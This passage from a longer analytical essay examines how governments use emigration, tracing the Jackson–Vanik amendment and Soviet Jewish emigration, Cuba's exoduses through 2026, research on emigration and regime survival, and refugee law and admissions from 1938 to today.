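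The president can restore these benefits by reporting to Congress that the country does none of the three things, and must update the report twice a year. He can also waive the requirement if he tells Congress that a waiver would substantially promote free emigration and that he has received assurances about the country's future conduct. The first waiver power lasted 18 months, and he can ask to extend it for a year at a time. Under the version in OpenJurist's *19 USC 2432*, Congress can stop an extension by passing a joint resolution, but it may have to override a veto.

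A government could thus obtain a waiver before it had let everyone go, but only by making promises to a foreign power about its own citizens.

### The bargain of 1974

Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, opposed the amendment but could not defeat it, so he tried to negotiate terms that both the Senate and the Soviet Union would accept. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, suggested 45,000 Jewish emigrants a year, but the amendment's main sponsors in the Senate wanted 75,000. The fullest account is Korey's *Jackson-Vanik*. Korey worked for the Jewish organisation B'nai B'rith and took part in the campaign for the amendment, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

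On 18 October 1974 Jackson announced a deal in an exchange of letters with Kissinger. The Soviet Union would stop punishing people who applied to emigrate, and it could refuse exit to those with security clearances for only three years after they had last seen sensitive information. Jackson would treat 60,000 emigrants a year as the minimum for compliance. In return, the president would get the power to waive the trade restrictions.

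Eight days later Gromyko handed Kissinger a letter denying that the Soviet Union had given such assurances. Kissinger did not mention the letter when he testified to the Senate in December, and the Senate approved the waiver by 88 votes to 0.

Meanwhile, Senator Adlai Stevenson III had proposed limiting US credits to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years. The Soviet Union hoped for more than $1 billion over three. If 60,000 people left each year, it would get about $1,250 in repayable credit per emigrant under the limit, compared with the roughly $5,600 it wanted. On 18 December, with the limit about to pass, the Soviet news agency published Gromyko's letter and rejected the whole arrangement. President Ford signed the Trade Act on 3 January 1975, and within weeks the Soviet government cancelled its 1972 trade agreement with the United States.

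Korey blames the credit limit for the collapse, and the timing in December supports him. But Gromyko had objected in October, right after Jackson made the terms public. Kissinger had always argued that Soviet leaders would see a public demand as an attack on their authority. The Senate had first voted for the credit limit in September, so Gromyko may have had both the limit and the publicity in mind.

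### Did the amendment raise emigration?

The figures to 1975 come from documents in the Reagan Library and count exit visas. Most later figures come from Korey and JTA's *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low*. Counts for the same year can differ by a few thousand, which does not change the pattern.

| Year | Jewish emigrants | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s (average) | 900 | Little legal emigration |
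| 1970 | 1,000 | Trials of activists |
| 1971 | 14,300 | Moscow sit-in; Kissinger visits Beijing |
| 1972 | 31,300 | Arms treaty and grain purchases; diploma tax |
| 1973 | 34,800 | Collection of the tax stops |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Bargaining over the amendment |
| 1975 | 13,200 | Amendment in force; trade agreement cancelled |
| 1978 | 28,000 | Talks on arms and trade |
| 1979 | 51,300 | Second arms treaty awaits a Senate vote |
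| 1985 | 1,140 | Renewed Cold War |
| 1986 | 914 | New decree tightens the rules |
| 1989 | 72,000 | Gorbachev's reforms |
| 1990 | 213,000 | Gorbachev's reforms |

Most of the first rise in emigration came before Jackson proposed his amendment, so the amendment cannot have caused it. Freedman attributes the rise first to Soviet fear of an alliance between the United States and China after Kissinger's visit to Beijing in July 1971, and then to the Soviet wish for American grain, technology and an arms treaty. His dating is a little shaky, because he puts emigration at about 200 a month until September 1971 and 3,000 by December, which would make at most 10,800 for the year. The actual total was higher, so the Soviet Union had probably begun letting more people leave before Kissinger's visit, and Korey dates the change to March.

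Critics of the law point to 1975, when emigration fell by about 7,000. A Carnegie Council article argues that the Soviet Union responded to the pressure by cutting exit visas further. But emigration had already fallen by 14,600 in 1974, so two-thirds of the two-year decline came before the law took effect. Soviet anger at the bill, which the House had passed in December 1973, may have contributed to the earlier fall. The October 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours may also have discouraged some people from applying.

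Then emigration nearly quadrupled, reaching 51,300 in 1979, although the law had not changed. Soviet leaders wanted the Senate to ratify the SALT II arms treaty, and the two governments were discussing trade and credits again. Defenders of Nixon and Kissinger credit détente for the increase. Supporters of the law say the Soviet government was trying to earn the benefits that Congress had withheld. Under both explanations, emigration would be high when relations were good, so the yearly totals cannot show which is right. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, relations soured and emigration collapsed, eventually to 914 a year, with the same law still in force.

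The distinction between détente and public pressure may also be too sharp. The arms treaty needed senators' votes, and senators had learned from Jackson's campaign to ask about emigration. The campaign may therefore have influenced Soviet policy even where no tariff was at stake.

Nixon maintained that Soviet leaders would concede more in private than in public. Brezhnev's unwritten order to stop collecting the tax partly fits this, since he wanted to hide the concession, but he made it because of a public bill. Public protest also changed Soviet conduct at home in the case of the Leningrad death sentences, which is hard to reconcile with Kissinger's view that the leaders could not give way to such protest.

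The refuseniks had the most to fear from a backlash, but those who spoke out supported the amendment. More than a hundred signed an appeal in April 1973, when American Jewish leaders seemed to waver, and the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov wrote to Congress in support that September. After emigration fell, seventy activists signed another letter defending the amendment. The signers may not have represented people who had hoped to leave quietly.

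A fairer criticism is that the Jackson–Vanik amendment made it difficult to reward progress. The Soviet Union let out more than 51,000 people in 1979 and still did not get normal US tariff rates. In 1987, The Christian Science Monitor argued in *Aid Soviet Jewish emigration* that the United States should stop demanding promises in advance and judge the Soviet Union by how many people left.

### The opening under Gorbachev

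Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and at first little changed. In December 1988 he promised the United Nations that his government would limit how long it could keep people from leaving on grounds of secrecy. Emigration passed Jackson's benchmark of 60,000 the next year, and the United States then waived the amendment's trade restrictions. The encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* argues that Jewish emigration rose sharply whenever Moscow wanted trade benefits, in 1978–79 and again in 1989–91.

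The Soviet economy was in trouble and Gorbachev wanted trade, so the amendment probably gave him a reason to let more Jews leave, though it is unlikely to have been the main one. A government interested only in the waiver could have stopped near 60,000, but 213,000 Jews left in 1990. In the same years Gorbachev also gave up using force to keep allied governments in power, which no American trade law required.

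Letting these people go was also a fairly small concession. Even in 1990, Jewish emigrants made up less than 0.1% of the Soviet population, whereas East Germany lost an average of more than 1% of its people a year before it built the Wall. Losing scientists hurt the Soviet Union, but emigration was never large enough to empty its factories. American pressure got some people out, but it did not require the Soviet government to change how it treated those who stayed.

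### A law that outlived its purpose

In 1994 President Clinton certified that Russia fully complied with the Jackson–Vanik amendment. This ended the yearly waivers, but Russia remained subject to the law. JTA's *Post-communist Russia Denies Some Jews Permission to Leave* (1997) reports that about 60 Russian Jews still could not emigrate because they once had access to state secrets.

Congress released Russia from the amendment in 2012, the year Russia joined the World Trade Organization. Russians had been free to emigrate for two decades by then, so the timing had more to do with American exporters, who would otherwise have missed some benefits of Russia's membership. In 2022 the United States suspended normal trade status for Russia over its invasion of Ukraine and for Belarus over its part in the war.

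The Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023) lists eight countries still covered by the amendment. Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan temporarily have normal tariffs, while Belarus, Cuba and North Korea do not. The same eight were still covered in July 2026, when Senator Steve Daines told a hearing that he hoped Congress would exempt the first five by the end of the year, according to Uzbekistan's state news agency, UZA (2026). A headline from the Central Asian news service Radio Azattyq asked why Congress has discussed repeal for many years without acting.

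Emigration hardly figures in the debate over Jackson–Vanik now. At a House hearing in September 2026, three of five witnesses backed repeal for Kazakhstan and other qualifying Central Asian states. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Takes Center Stage in U.S. House Critical Minerals Hearing* (2026) describes a discussion about uranium, titanium and competition with Russia and China. Kazakhstan supplies more than a quarter of US uranium imports. Some human rights groups want to keep the law as leverage, and in 2020 two of them urged the United States to stop certifying Tajikistan because of human rights concerns there in general.

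That leverage is weak because nobody expects the United States to use it. Successive administrations have certified Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan as compliant every year since 1997. The threat worked best in March 1973, when Brezhnev badly wanted a trade agreement and could rescue it by dropping a tax that raised little money. It weakened in 1974, when Congress cut the credits on offer, and again after 1979, when little of the trade deal was left to lose. The law still applies to North Korea, but that country has no normal trade with the United States to lose.

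## Cuba: mass departure under a government that survives

East Germany had lost about 15% of its people in twelve years when it built its wall. Cuba has lost a comparable share, and perhaps a much larger one, in half that time, yet the communist government that grew out of Fidel Castro's 1959 revolution is still in power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Inside Cuba’s Mass Exodus*, published in September 2026, puts departures since 2020 at between 1.6 million, a figure from Cuban officials, and 2.75 million, a figure from the Cuban demographer Juan Carlos Albizu-Campos.

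| Departures | People | Approximate share of the population at the time |
|---|---|---|
| After the revolution, 1959–62 | 250,000 | 3.5% |
| Freedom Flights, 1965–73 | 250,000 | 3% |
| Mariel boatlift, 1980 | 125,000 | 1.3% |
| Rafters, 1994 | 35,000 | 0.3% |
| Since 2020 | 1.6–2.75 million | 13–25% |

The latest exodus is two and a half to four times as large as the previous four combined. The earlier ones show more about how the government used emigration, because Castro himself chose to let people leave in 1965, 1980 and 1994.

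### From the revolution to the Freedom Flights

Officials of the overthrown government, landowners, managers and professionals left first, as the new government seized large farms and then most big businesses. About half of Cuba's doctors left. The government let most of these people go, but it soon required an exit permit and confiscated whatever they left behind. Their departure gave it houses and businesses to hand out and removed many of the people best placed to organise against it, but it also deprived the country of skills that took years to replace.

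Direct flights to the United States stopped during the missile crisis of October 1962, leaving few legal ways out. By 1965 Cubans had lived with food rationing for three years, and many had relatives in Florida whom they could not join. That September Castro announced that exiles could fetch their families by boat from the port of Camarioca. A few thousand people left within weeks, many in small, unsafe boats. The United States then agreed to replace the boatlift with an airlift, the Freedom Flights, which carried people from Varadero to Miami until 1973.

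Cuba did not let men of military age or many workers with needed skills leave. People who applied to leave usually lost their jobs, and the government sent many of them to do farm work while they waited. The policy used selective emigration as a safety valve for discontent, but it also punished applicants in much the way East Germany later did to discourage the half-hearted.

American law made the wait worthwhile. The Cuban Adjustment Act of 1966 let Cubans apply for permanent residence after two years in the United States, later reduced to one, if officials had admitted them or granted them parole. Parole is permission to enter without a visa. Hardly any other nationality had such an easy route to residence. In terms of Clark and colleagues' game, the act raised E, the value of leaving, for almost everyone on the island.

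### Mariel and the rafters

In 1979 more than 100,000 exiles visited Cuba after the government relaxed its rules on family visits. They brought presents and stories of prosperity to a country whose economy was doing badly. In April 1980 six Cubans drove a bus into the grounds of the Peruvian embassy in Havana, and a guard died in the shooting. Peru refused to hand them over, so Castro withdrew the remaining guards. About 10,000 people crowded into the embassy within days.

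Castro then invited exiles to collect their relatives from the port of Mariel. By October about 125,000 people had crossed to Florida. Cuban officials put some prisoners and psychiatric patients on the boats. Castro called the emigrants scum, and government-organised crowds beat and humiliated people who had asked to leave.

Some Cubans went to the police and declared themselves criminals or homosexuals, because that could get them permission to leave sooner. East Germany faced a similar risk that people would make trouble to get out, but false confessions did Castro little harm because they supported his claim that only misfits wanted to leave.

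In 1991 Cuba lost its Soviet subsidies, and its economy shrank by about a third in a few years. People hijacked ferries and put to sea on inner tubes. On 5 August 1994 a crowd on Havana's waterfront staged the largest protest since the revolution. Within days Castro announced that the coastguard would no longer stop people from leaving, and about 35,000 set out on rafts. This is probably the clearest case of a ruler responding to a protest by allowing emigration to relieve unrest.

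The 35,000 people who left were only about 0.3% of the population, so their departure can hardly have calmed the country by itself. The police had already broken up the protest, and that autumn the government let farmers sell food at market prices, which helped many Cubans who did not want to leave eat a little better.

The rafters also gave Castro leverage over Washington. President Clinton, who did not want another Mariel, sent people intercepted at sea to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay. In September 1994 he agreed to admit at least 20,000 Cubans a year, and Cuba went back to stopping rafts. From May 1995 the United States returned most Cubans it caught at sea but usually let those who reached land stay, a policy known as "wet foot, dry foot".

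While the American campaign for Soviet Jews used trade to make the Soviet government let them leave, Castro let Cubans leave in 1965 and 1994 to make the United States negotiate. The game between a state and a citizen leaves out this bargaining power, which depends on the receiving country fearing a sudden influx. East Germany would have found it harder to use emigration as a threat against West Germany, which welcomed new arrivals.

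### The end of the exit permit

Until 2013, Cubans needed an exit permit, known as the white card, and a letter of invitation from abroad to leave the country. Together they cost several times what most state employees earned in a month. In January 2013 the government of Raúl Castro, Fidel's brother and successor, abolished both requirements. It also let Cubans stay abroad for 24 months without losing their rights at home, up from 11. The government could expect emigrants who kept those rights to visit, spend and send money.

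The Cuban government had replaced a general exit visa with exit bans on people it particularly wanted to hold or punish. Officials could still refuse a passport for reasons of national security or "public interest", and from December 2015 many specialist doctors again needed permission to travel. Critics of the government sometimes learned at the airport that they could not board. ADN América (2024) reports that a study of more than 50 countries by the American organisation Freedom House singled out Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela for this kind of repression.

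In January 2017 President Obama ended the "wet foot, dry foot" policy, so Cubans who reached American soil without a visa were no longer almost certain to be allowed to stay. The Adjustment Act remained in force, and Cubans whom officials paroled into the country could still use it.

### The protests of 2021 and the exodus

The pandemic emptied Cuba's hotels, and a currency reform in January 2021 raised prices sharply. On 11 July thousands demonstrated in dozens of towns, some shouting "freedom". The police arrested more than a thousand people, and courts sentenced some to over twenty years in prison.

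In November 2021 Nicaragua, an ally of Cuba, stopped requiring visas from Cubans, who could then fly to Managua and travel overland to the United States. American border officials recorded more than 220,000 encounters with Cubans in the year to September 2022. No public evidence proves that the Cuban government asked for the change, but it did nothing to stop the flights.

A 28-year-old biologist whom the Council on Foreign Relations calls Anita lost her job in 2021, when the state laboratories that employed her ran out of money. She could not reliably feed herself, and she saw friends go to jail for protesting. She bought a one-way ticket to Guyana and now lives in Brazil. She is hard to classify as either an economic or a political emigrant, but in either case the Cuban government lost both a biologist and a possible protester.

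The government handled well-known opponents individually. José Daniel Ferrer, who led one of the main dissident groups, spent most of the four years after the protests in prison. In October 2025 he went from prison to exile in Miami.

In January 2023 the United States began to offer parole to Cubans, Haitians, Nicaraguans and Venezuelans who had an American sponsor, up to 30,000 people a month in total. President Trump ended the programme in 2025, cancelled the parole of people already in the country, and suspended most new visas for Cubans. More Cubans have since headed for countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Uruguay.

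Large protests preceded the exodus, and later ones, mostly over blackouts and food, were smaller. The decline is equally consistent with emigration acting as a safety valve and with deterrence, since the people who stayed had seen earlier protesters punished.

### The government in late 2026

In January 2026, after American forces intervened in Venezuela, the Trump administration cut off Cuba's oil. Cuba was already struggling to supply electricity, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Agony in Cuba Amid Third Nationwide Blackout in Six Months* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *More hardship in fuel-starved Cuba, hit by third nationwide blackout this year* (2026) reports that the third blackout, in July, left 9.6 million people without power.

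Cuba's contacts with Washington have produced no visible results. On 24 September Cuba's deputy foreign minister, Carlos Fernández de Cossío, said he saw no progress after months of messages and meetings, according to Xinhua's *Cuba afirma inexistencia de avances en contactos con EE. UU* (2026). In October Cuba's top diplomat in Washington denied that formal negotiations had begun. The State Department said the two sides were still talking, though without results, as the independent Cuban newspaper 14ymedio reported in *Cuba y EE UU se comunican por WhatsApp y teléfono* (2026).

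On 20 November President Miguel Díaz-Canel told students at a shooting exercise that he wanted dialogue with the United States, but without pressure or any questioning of Cuba's political system. The army was holding drills every Friday in case of an American attack. 14ymedio's *Díaz-Canel quiere “acercamiento, cooperación y diálogo” con EE UU* (2026) also quotes Trump as saying he would consider military intervention and wanted the Cuban question resolved before he leaves office in 2029.

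The Cuban government has so far survived an exceptionally large loss of people. We cannot tell from Cuba alone whether emigration helped it do so, because we do not know what would have happened if the same people had stayed.

### Comparisons across many dictatorships

Miller and Peters (2020), two of the political scientists who later studied the East German files, ask in *Restraining the Huddled Masses* which autocracies worldwide restrict emigration and which survive. Because regimes in trouble produce emigrants, a simple comparison would make emigration look like the cause of the trouble. They therefore used half a century of data on migration between pairs of countries to calculate how many people each country could be expected to lose, and to which destinations, given its geography and its social and economic circumstances.

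They found that autocracies where more people were expected to emigrate for economic reasons were more likely to survive and tended to let people leave more freely. Where emigrants were expected to go mostly to democracies, countries were more likely to democratise, and rulers restricted exit in response. Emigration can leave a more loyal population behind and bring in investment, trade and remittances, but it also exposes citizens to democracy abroad.

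*Emigration and Political Contestation*, by the same two authors, studies unrest from 1960 to 2010. They again had to separate the effect of emigration from its causes, so they used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that changes how many people emigrate but has no other influence on protest. Suppose a convenient location adds two emigrants per thousand people each year, and countries with such a location have 6% fewer protests. Each additional emigrant per thousand would then account for 3% fewer protests.

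More emigration reduced political violence, strikes and peaceful protests, but larger flows to democracies increased peaceful protest in autocracies. The weak point of such estimates is the assumption that the instrument for emigration is linked to protest only through emigration. Living next to a rich democracy can expose people to its television and trade even if nobody moves there.

Barry, Clay and colleagues (2014), in *Freedom of foreign movement, economic opportunities abroad, and protest in non-democratic regimes*, studied whether governments let people travel, and not how many left. Free movement went with less unrest when emigrants could find work, but with more protest when unemployment in rich countries was high. A formula with invented numbers shows how the sign can change:

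effect of free movement on protest (%) = −12 + 1.5 × unemployment abroad (%)

Free movement lowers protest by 4.5% when unemployment abroad is 5%, makes no difference at 8%, and raises protest by 3% at 10%.

The first half of this result is easy to explain, because people with jobs waiting abroad have less reason to protest at home. The second half is odder, because a right to leave that nobody can use should make no difference, so something else must be adding to protest. Governments that allow travel may also tend to be gentler with demonstrators, which would become visible only when the jobs abroad disappear.

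American admission rules have affected Cuban emigration more than American unemployment has. If emigration reduces protest, then protest should have become more likely when the United States closed its door to Cubans in 2025. But the oil cut-off a year later gave people another strong reason to protest, so any rise in unrest since then would be hard to attribute to either one.

José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2014) find in *No Way Out* that authoritarian regimes that restrict travel tend to be more stable, which seems to contradict the safety-valve argument altogether.

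### Why the findings conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing exit restrictions with actual departures. Cuba had strict exit controls in 1980 and still lost 125,000 people in six months, because Castro suspended the controls when it suited him. Cubans could leave fairly freely after 2013, but the great exodus began only in 2021. A government can therefore use emigration as a safety valve even when its exit rules are strict, and may not need to when they are loose.

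A regime's stability may also affect whether people can leave, since a secure government can police its borders and a collapsing one loses control of them. In East Germany, for example, free travel was followed by the end of the regime. If the regime was already failing for other reasons, a statistical comparison would overstate the danger that exit posed to it.

Cuba is a hard case for Miller and Peters to explain, because most of its emigrants went to a democracy 150 kilometres away and the regime still survived. At least until 2013, Cuba did fit their finding that rulers in this position restrict exit. For two decades the government also limited contact with emigrants, and few of them came back to live, so American political habits had little chance to spread through returning relatives. Contact with emigrants became much easier after Cuba introduced mobile internet in 2018, and people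 used it to share videos of the 2021 protests as they happened.

Emigrants do not necessarily adopt the politics of the country they move to. *Bringing autocracy home?* (Gaikwad, Hanson and Toth, 2025) reports a field experiment that helped people in India move to the Persian Gulf. The migrants came to trust India's democratic institutions more than the comparison group did, and were no more willing to give up democracy for economic growth. India is a democracy, though, so people who leave one dictatorship for another might respond differently.

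The East German release of 1984 brought only a brief calm, while Cuba went 27 years after the departures of 1994 without another protest on the scale of that year's. A study that relates emigration to protests in the same year can find a calming effect and miss what happens later. One that covers decades may pick up the spread of ideas from abroad, along with much else that changed over the period.

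According to the argument that emigration acts as a safety valve, the people who leave are unusually discontented. The political scientist Justin Gest argues that they are also unusually supportive of democracy.

### The democratic drain

*Democratic Drain* (Gest 2026) combines interviews with data from 149 countries. Emigrants, including those with no interest in politics, tend to support democratic institutions and liberal norms more than compatriots who stay. Gest calls this loss a democratic drain, by analogy with brain drain. Opposition coalitions lose members, and civic groups lose organisers and donors.

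Gest's main example in *The Democratic Drain Behind Failed Uprisings* is Iran, which has lost as many as seven million people to emigration since the 1970s. Some were dissidents, but many were doctors, students and business owners who might never have joined a protest. Anger at the government is still widespread, and hundreds of thousands of Iranians have risked their lives in demonstrations. Gest argues that anger is not enough without the organisation, trust and money that the emigrants would have provided.

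Emigration can change the balance of opinion in a country, but the size of the effect depends on how many people leave. Suppose 40% of a country's people are firm democrats, compared with 60% of its emigrants. If a quarter of the population leaves, 75 of every 100 people remain, and 25 of them are democrats, or 33%. If 13% leave, the share falls to 37%, and if only 1% leave, it hardly changes. Both Cuban estimates allow a noticeable shift, but even losing a quarter of the population would leave many democrats.

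Emigration weakens an opposition more if the people who leave are hard to replace. Losing a few hundred experienced organisers would not change the results of an opinion poll, but without them a protest may never spread beyond one neighbourhood. This helps Gest's argument in Cuba, where leading dissidents have gone into exile, but it also means that average attitudes are not quite the right evidence for it. The studies of protest and regime survival test the effect of these departures more directly.

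*Does Immigration Lead to ‘Democratic Drain’ and Illiberalism in Native Countries?*, The UnPopulist's review of Gest's book, also finds strong evidence for the opposite case. Peters accepts that departures can leave an autocrat with a more favourable population, but argues in *Overseas Voting Isn’t the Only Way Migration Affects Democracy* that emigrants also send or bring home money, skills and democratic norms. She concludes that spreading democracy may take more migration.

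Gest does not want to restrict emigration either. He holds regimes responsible for their own survival, and recommends that democracies support unions, student groups and local journalists as well as exiles. That would be difficult in Cuba, because the government allows hardly any independent organisations and treats foreign support for them as subversion.

### Losing the people who keep the country running

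Emigration may have protected the Cuban government from protest while making the country steadily harder to govern. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a farm two hours east of Havana that once employed 200 people and now employs two dozen, half of them over sixty. The manager has money to fill the farm's vacancies but cannot find workers, and elsewhere crops rot in the fields. Public services are failing partly because so many teachers, doctors and nurses have left.

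Doctors also matter to the Cuban state because it sends them abroad and keeps much of what foreign governments pay for them, which makes medical services one of its main sources of foreign money. Official statistics showed about 12,000 fewer doctors in 2022 than a year earlier. Washington is also pressing developing countries not to hire Cuban medical staff, as Fernández de Cossío complained in September. In Clark and colleagues' game, L, the value of a citizen who stays, is high for a doctor, so one would expect the state to offer doctors concessions. Because it has so little to offer, it has mostly tried to stop them from travelling.

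The shortages of 2026 are poor evidence of what emigration alone has done, since a country without fuel would have failing hospitals and idle farms even if nobody had left. The farm manager's account is better evidence because he has the money to hire people, but it covers only one farm.

The speed of emigration probably explains part of the difference from East Germany. Relative to population, East Germans were leaving five to nine times as fast in early November 1989 as Cubans have on average since 2021. A hospital can merge wards and cut services if it loses a nurse every month, but if it loses half its staff in a few weeks, it may have to close, which everybody would notice.

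An exodus can also weaken a government and its opponents at the same time. A country with fewer young people has fewer police recruits and fewer potential protesters. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Cuba's ageing society can still produce the mass protests that Trump's administration hopes for. If it is right, the loss of workers might leave the state barely able to function, but no one inside the country strong enough to replace it. A new government would inherit the same empty farms and clinics, with no proven way to bring millions of people back.

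## Refugees in 1938 and today: a right to leave without a right to enter

Under international law, Cubans had a right to leave Cuba but no right to enter the United States, so they lost no right of entry when the United States suspended most new visas for them in 2025. Since 1948 governments have written the right to leave into several agreements while continuing to decide for themselves whom to admit.

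### The law on leaving and entering

Article 13(2) of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to leave any country, "including his own", and to return to his own country. Article 12(2) of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (Centre for International Law, 1966) also makes everyone "free to leave any country, including his own". Unlike the Declaration, the Covenant is a treaty and binds the states that have ratified it.

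Article 12(3) permits restrictions on leaving only if they meet three conditions:

- a law provides for them;
- the state needs them for its security, to keep public order, to safeguard health or morals, or to protect other people's rights;
- they are consistent with the other rights in the Covenant.

Article 4 also allows a state to suspend the right during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires.

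The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, reads these exceptions narrowly. Its General Comment 27 of 1999, reprinted in *General Comments and Recommendations*, requires states to use the least intrusive restriction that would work and treats a passport as part of the right to leave. It also rejects holding people back merely because they know state secrets, a common Soviet ground for refusal. The obstacles it criticises include requirements for employers' letters or invitations from abroad, excessive passport fees and the sacking of applicants. Soviet Jews or Cubans would have recognised most of these.

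The committee cannot force a government to comply. The Soviet Union and East Germany ratified the Covenant in 1973 and continued to stop people from leaving. China and Cuba have signed it but not ratified it.

The right to leave a country comes with no matching right to enter another. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 15, The position of aliens under the Covenant* (1986) calls admission "in principle a matter for the State to decide". It adds that a foreigner may have some protection at the border when discrimination, inhuman treatment or family life is at issue.

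Refugees have somewhat more protection. Article 14 of the Universal Declaration gives people a right "to seek and to enjoy" asylum from persecution. An earlier draft included a right to "be granted" asylum, but governments removed it. Article 33 of the 1951 Refugee Convention forbids states from returning refugees to places where their life or freedom would be in danger because of their race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinion. It makes an exception for people who threaten the host country's security. Article 31 of the Convention protects refugees from punishment for entering illegally if they come directly from danger, report promptly and show good cause.

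A person must be outside their own country to be a refugee under the 1951 Refugee Convention, so a foreign embassy can refuse a visa to a dissident who is still at home. The Convention's ban on sending refugees back also gives governments a reason to stop them from arriving.

### Germany in 1938

About 503,000 people in Germany were Jewish by religion when Hitler took power in 1933. Unlike East Germany's later rulers, the Nazi government wanted these people to leave. It took away their rights and livelihoods to make them go, and it also wanted their property.

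From 1934, emigrants with assets of 50,000 Reichsmarks or an annual income above 20,000 had to pay a 25% flight tax. *The Refugee's Dilemma*, by Buggle, Mayer and colleagues, explains that emigrants also had to put their money into accounts from which they could send only small fractions abroad. It cites an estimate that these rules together amounted to a 77% tax between 1933 and 1937, which would have left a family with 23,000 of its 100,000 Reichsmarks on arrival in a new country. Many countries considered applicants' means before issuing a visa, so Germany was making it harder for the people it wanted to expel to get into other countries.

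In July 1938 delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss the refugees. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Evian Conference* describes nine days of sympathetic speeches, after which almost every country declined to take more people. Venezuela's delegate was reluctant to disturb his country's "demographic equilibrium", according to the encyclopedia entry *Evian Conference*. The Dominican Republic made a generous offer, though few refugees ended up there. Anne Frank House's *Évian Conference* also lists Haiti as willing to take refugees. The German government remarked with pleasure that the countries criticising its treatment of Jews did not want them either.

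In 1924, the United States set its quota for Germany and Austria at 27,370 immigrants a year. It did not fill the quota in the early 1930s, partly because consuls turned away applicants who might need public support. After the pogroms of November 1938, more than 300,000 people were waiting for American visas, enough to fill the quota for eleven years. A bill to admit 20,000 refugee children failed in Congress.

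In May 1939 the liner St. Louis left Hamburg with 937 passengers, most of them Jews who planned to wait in Cuba for American visas. Cuba had cancelled most of their landing permits and let only 28 ashore. The United States did not let the others land, and the ship returned to Europe, where Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands each admitted some of them. Of the 620 who went to the three continental countries, 254 died in the Holocaust.

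Germany banned Jewish emigration in late 1941 and began mass deportations.

### What the closed doors cost

Buggle and colleagues used German archival records on individual Jewish residents to estimate how many more people could have escaped. They examined how people responded when acquaintances emigrated or were detained by the police. Neighbours might leave at the same time for the same local reasons, so the researchers compared people of similar age from the same town who had since moved to different ones.

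They then simulated different policies from 1936 onwards for 167,108 adults, of whom 62,969 had emigrated and an estimated 99,434 had died after deportation. The ranges below come from two ways of estimating the model.

| Change from 1936 | Emigrants | Deaths after deportation |
|---|---|---|
| United States admits 5,000 more people that year | Up 8.5–13.6% | Down 5.1–7.8% |
| Palestine remains as open as in 1935 | Up 7.3–10.5% | Down 4.4–6.1% |
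| Destinations drop work restrictions on refugees | Up 12.2–20.3% | Down 5.9–10.2% |
| Sea passages overseas cost half as much | Up 9.7–13.8% | Down 5.7–8.0% |
| Jews expect the detention rates of 1938–39 | Up 2.6–4.3% | Down 1.3–2.2% |

On the lower estimate, if the United States had admitted 5,000 more people, about 5,350 more would have emigrated. Without the influence of earlier emigrants on their acquaintances, the increase would have been only about 2,500, because some of those admitted would have emigrated anyway. Emigrants could help others follow, and each departure gave those who remained less reason to stay. Lueders found something similar in East Germany after 1984.

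Permission to work would have helped the most people leave, but some would have gone to countries that Germany later occupied. The Nazis deported 54% of the Jews who had emigrated from Germany to the Netherlands.

Buggle and colleagues conclude that barriers abroad kept more Jews in Germany than failure to recognise the danger did. The evidence that barriers kept people in is stronger than the evidence that they mattered more than poor foresight. The researchers simulated better foresight by letting people anticipate the detentions of 1938 and 1939 but not the genocide, a limit they acknowledge. They also had no data on individual wealth, which probably affected who could leave.

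German Jews could not use the threat of leaving to win better treatment, because the government wanted them gone. In Clark and colleagues' game, this means L (the value to the state of a citizen who stays) was negative. More visas would have saved lives without restraining the regime.

### American admissions in 2025 and 2026

President Trump suspended refugee admissions, with exceptions, on his first day back in office in January 2025. Most figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Refugee Admissions Program in FY2025 and FY2026* (2026). American fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year.

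| Fiscal year | Ceiling | Refugees admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 231,700 | 207,116 |
| 2024 | 125,000 | About 100,000 |
| 2025 | 125,000 | 38,102, over 98% of them by the end of January |
| 2026 | 7,500, then 17,500 | 7,730 by 30 June |
| 2027 | 17,500 | Year in progress |

The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination on Refugee Admissions for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) set the original ceiling of 7,500. In May 2026 Trump cited an emergency and added 10,000 places for Afrikaners, members of South Africa's white Afrikaans-speaking minority (Federal Register, 2026). All but three of the refugees admitted by the end of June were South African. South Africa's government denies persecuting Afrikaners. Because voters can remove that government, these places do almost nothing for people living under entrenched regimes.

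Refugee Council USA (2026) reports that the American ceiling on refugee admissions for 2027 is again 17,500, mainly for Afrikaners. The group campaigns for resettlement and considers its continuing suspension unlawful. It puts the number of refugees worldwide at 41.6 million, or about 2,400 for every American place.

Travel bans close other routes. In June 2025 Trump barred most entry from twelve countries, including Iran, Eritrea and Myanmar, and restricted entry from seven more, including Cuba. In October the International Rescue Committee (2025) noted that the ban and the suspension together excluded most refugees without a special exemption. An expansion in December brought the list to 39 countries and also stopped Afghans with special visas for helping the American mission in their country.

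### Stopping people before they arrive

Refugees can seldom get a visa to claim asylum. In 2016 a Syrian family from Aleppo applied for one at the Belgian embassy in Beirut, and Belgium refused. The EU's highest court ruled the next year that EU law did not require Belgium to issue the visa. If the family had reached Belgium on their own, Belgium would have had to consider their asylum claim.

Flying to the EU without a visa is nearly impossible, because EU countries fine airlines thousands of euros for each passenger who arrives without the right documents. Suppose an airline makes €50 on a ticket and the fine is €3,000. On average, it loses money by carrying anyone with more than a one in 60 chance of incurring the fine, so its staff have reason to turn away a passenger with doubtful papers, even one in danger. The Human Rights Committee has asked governments to report on such fines where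 they affect people's right to leave another country.

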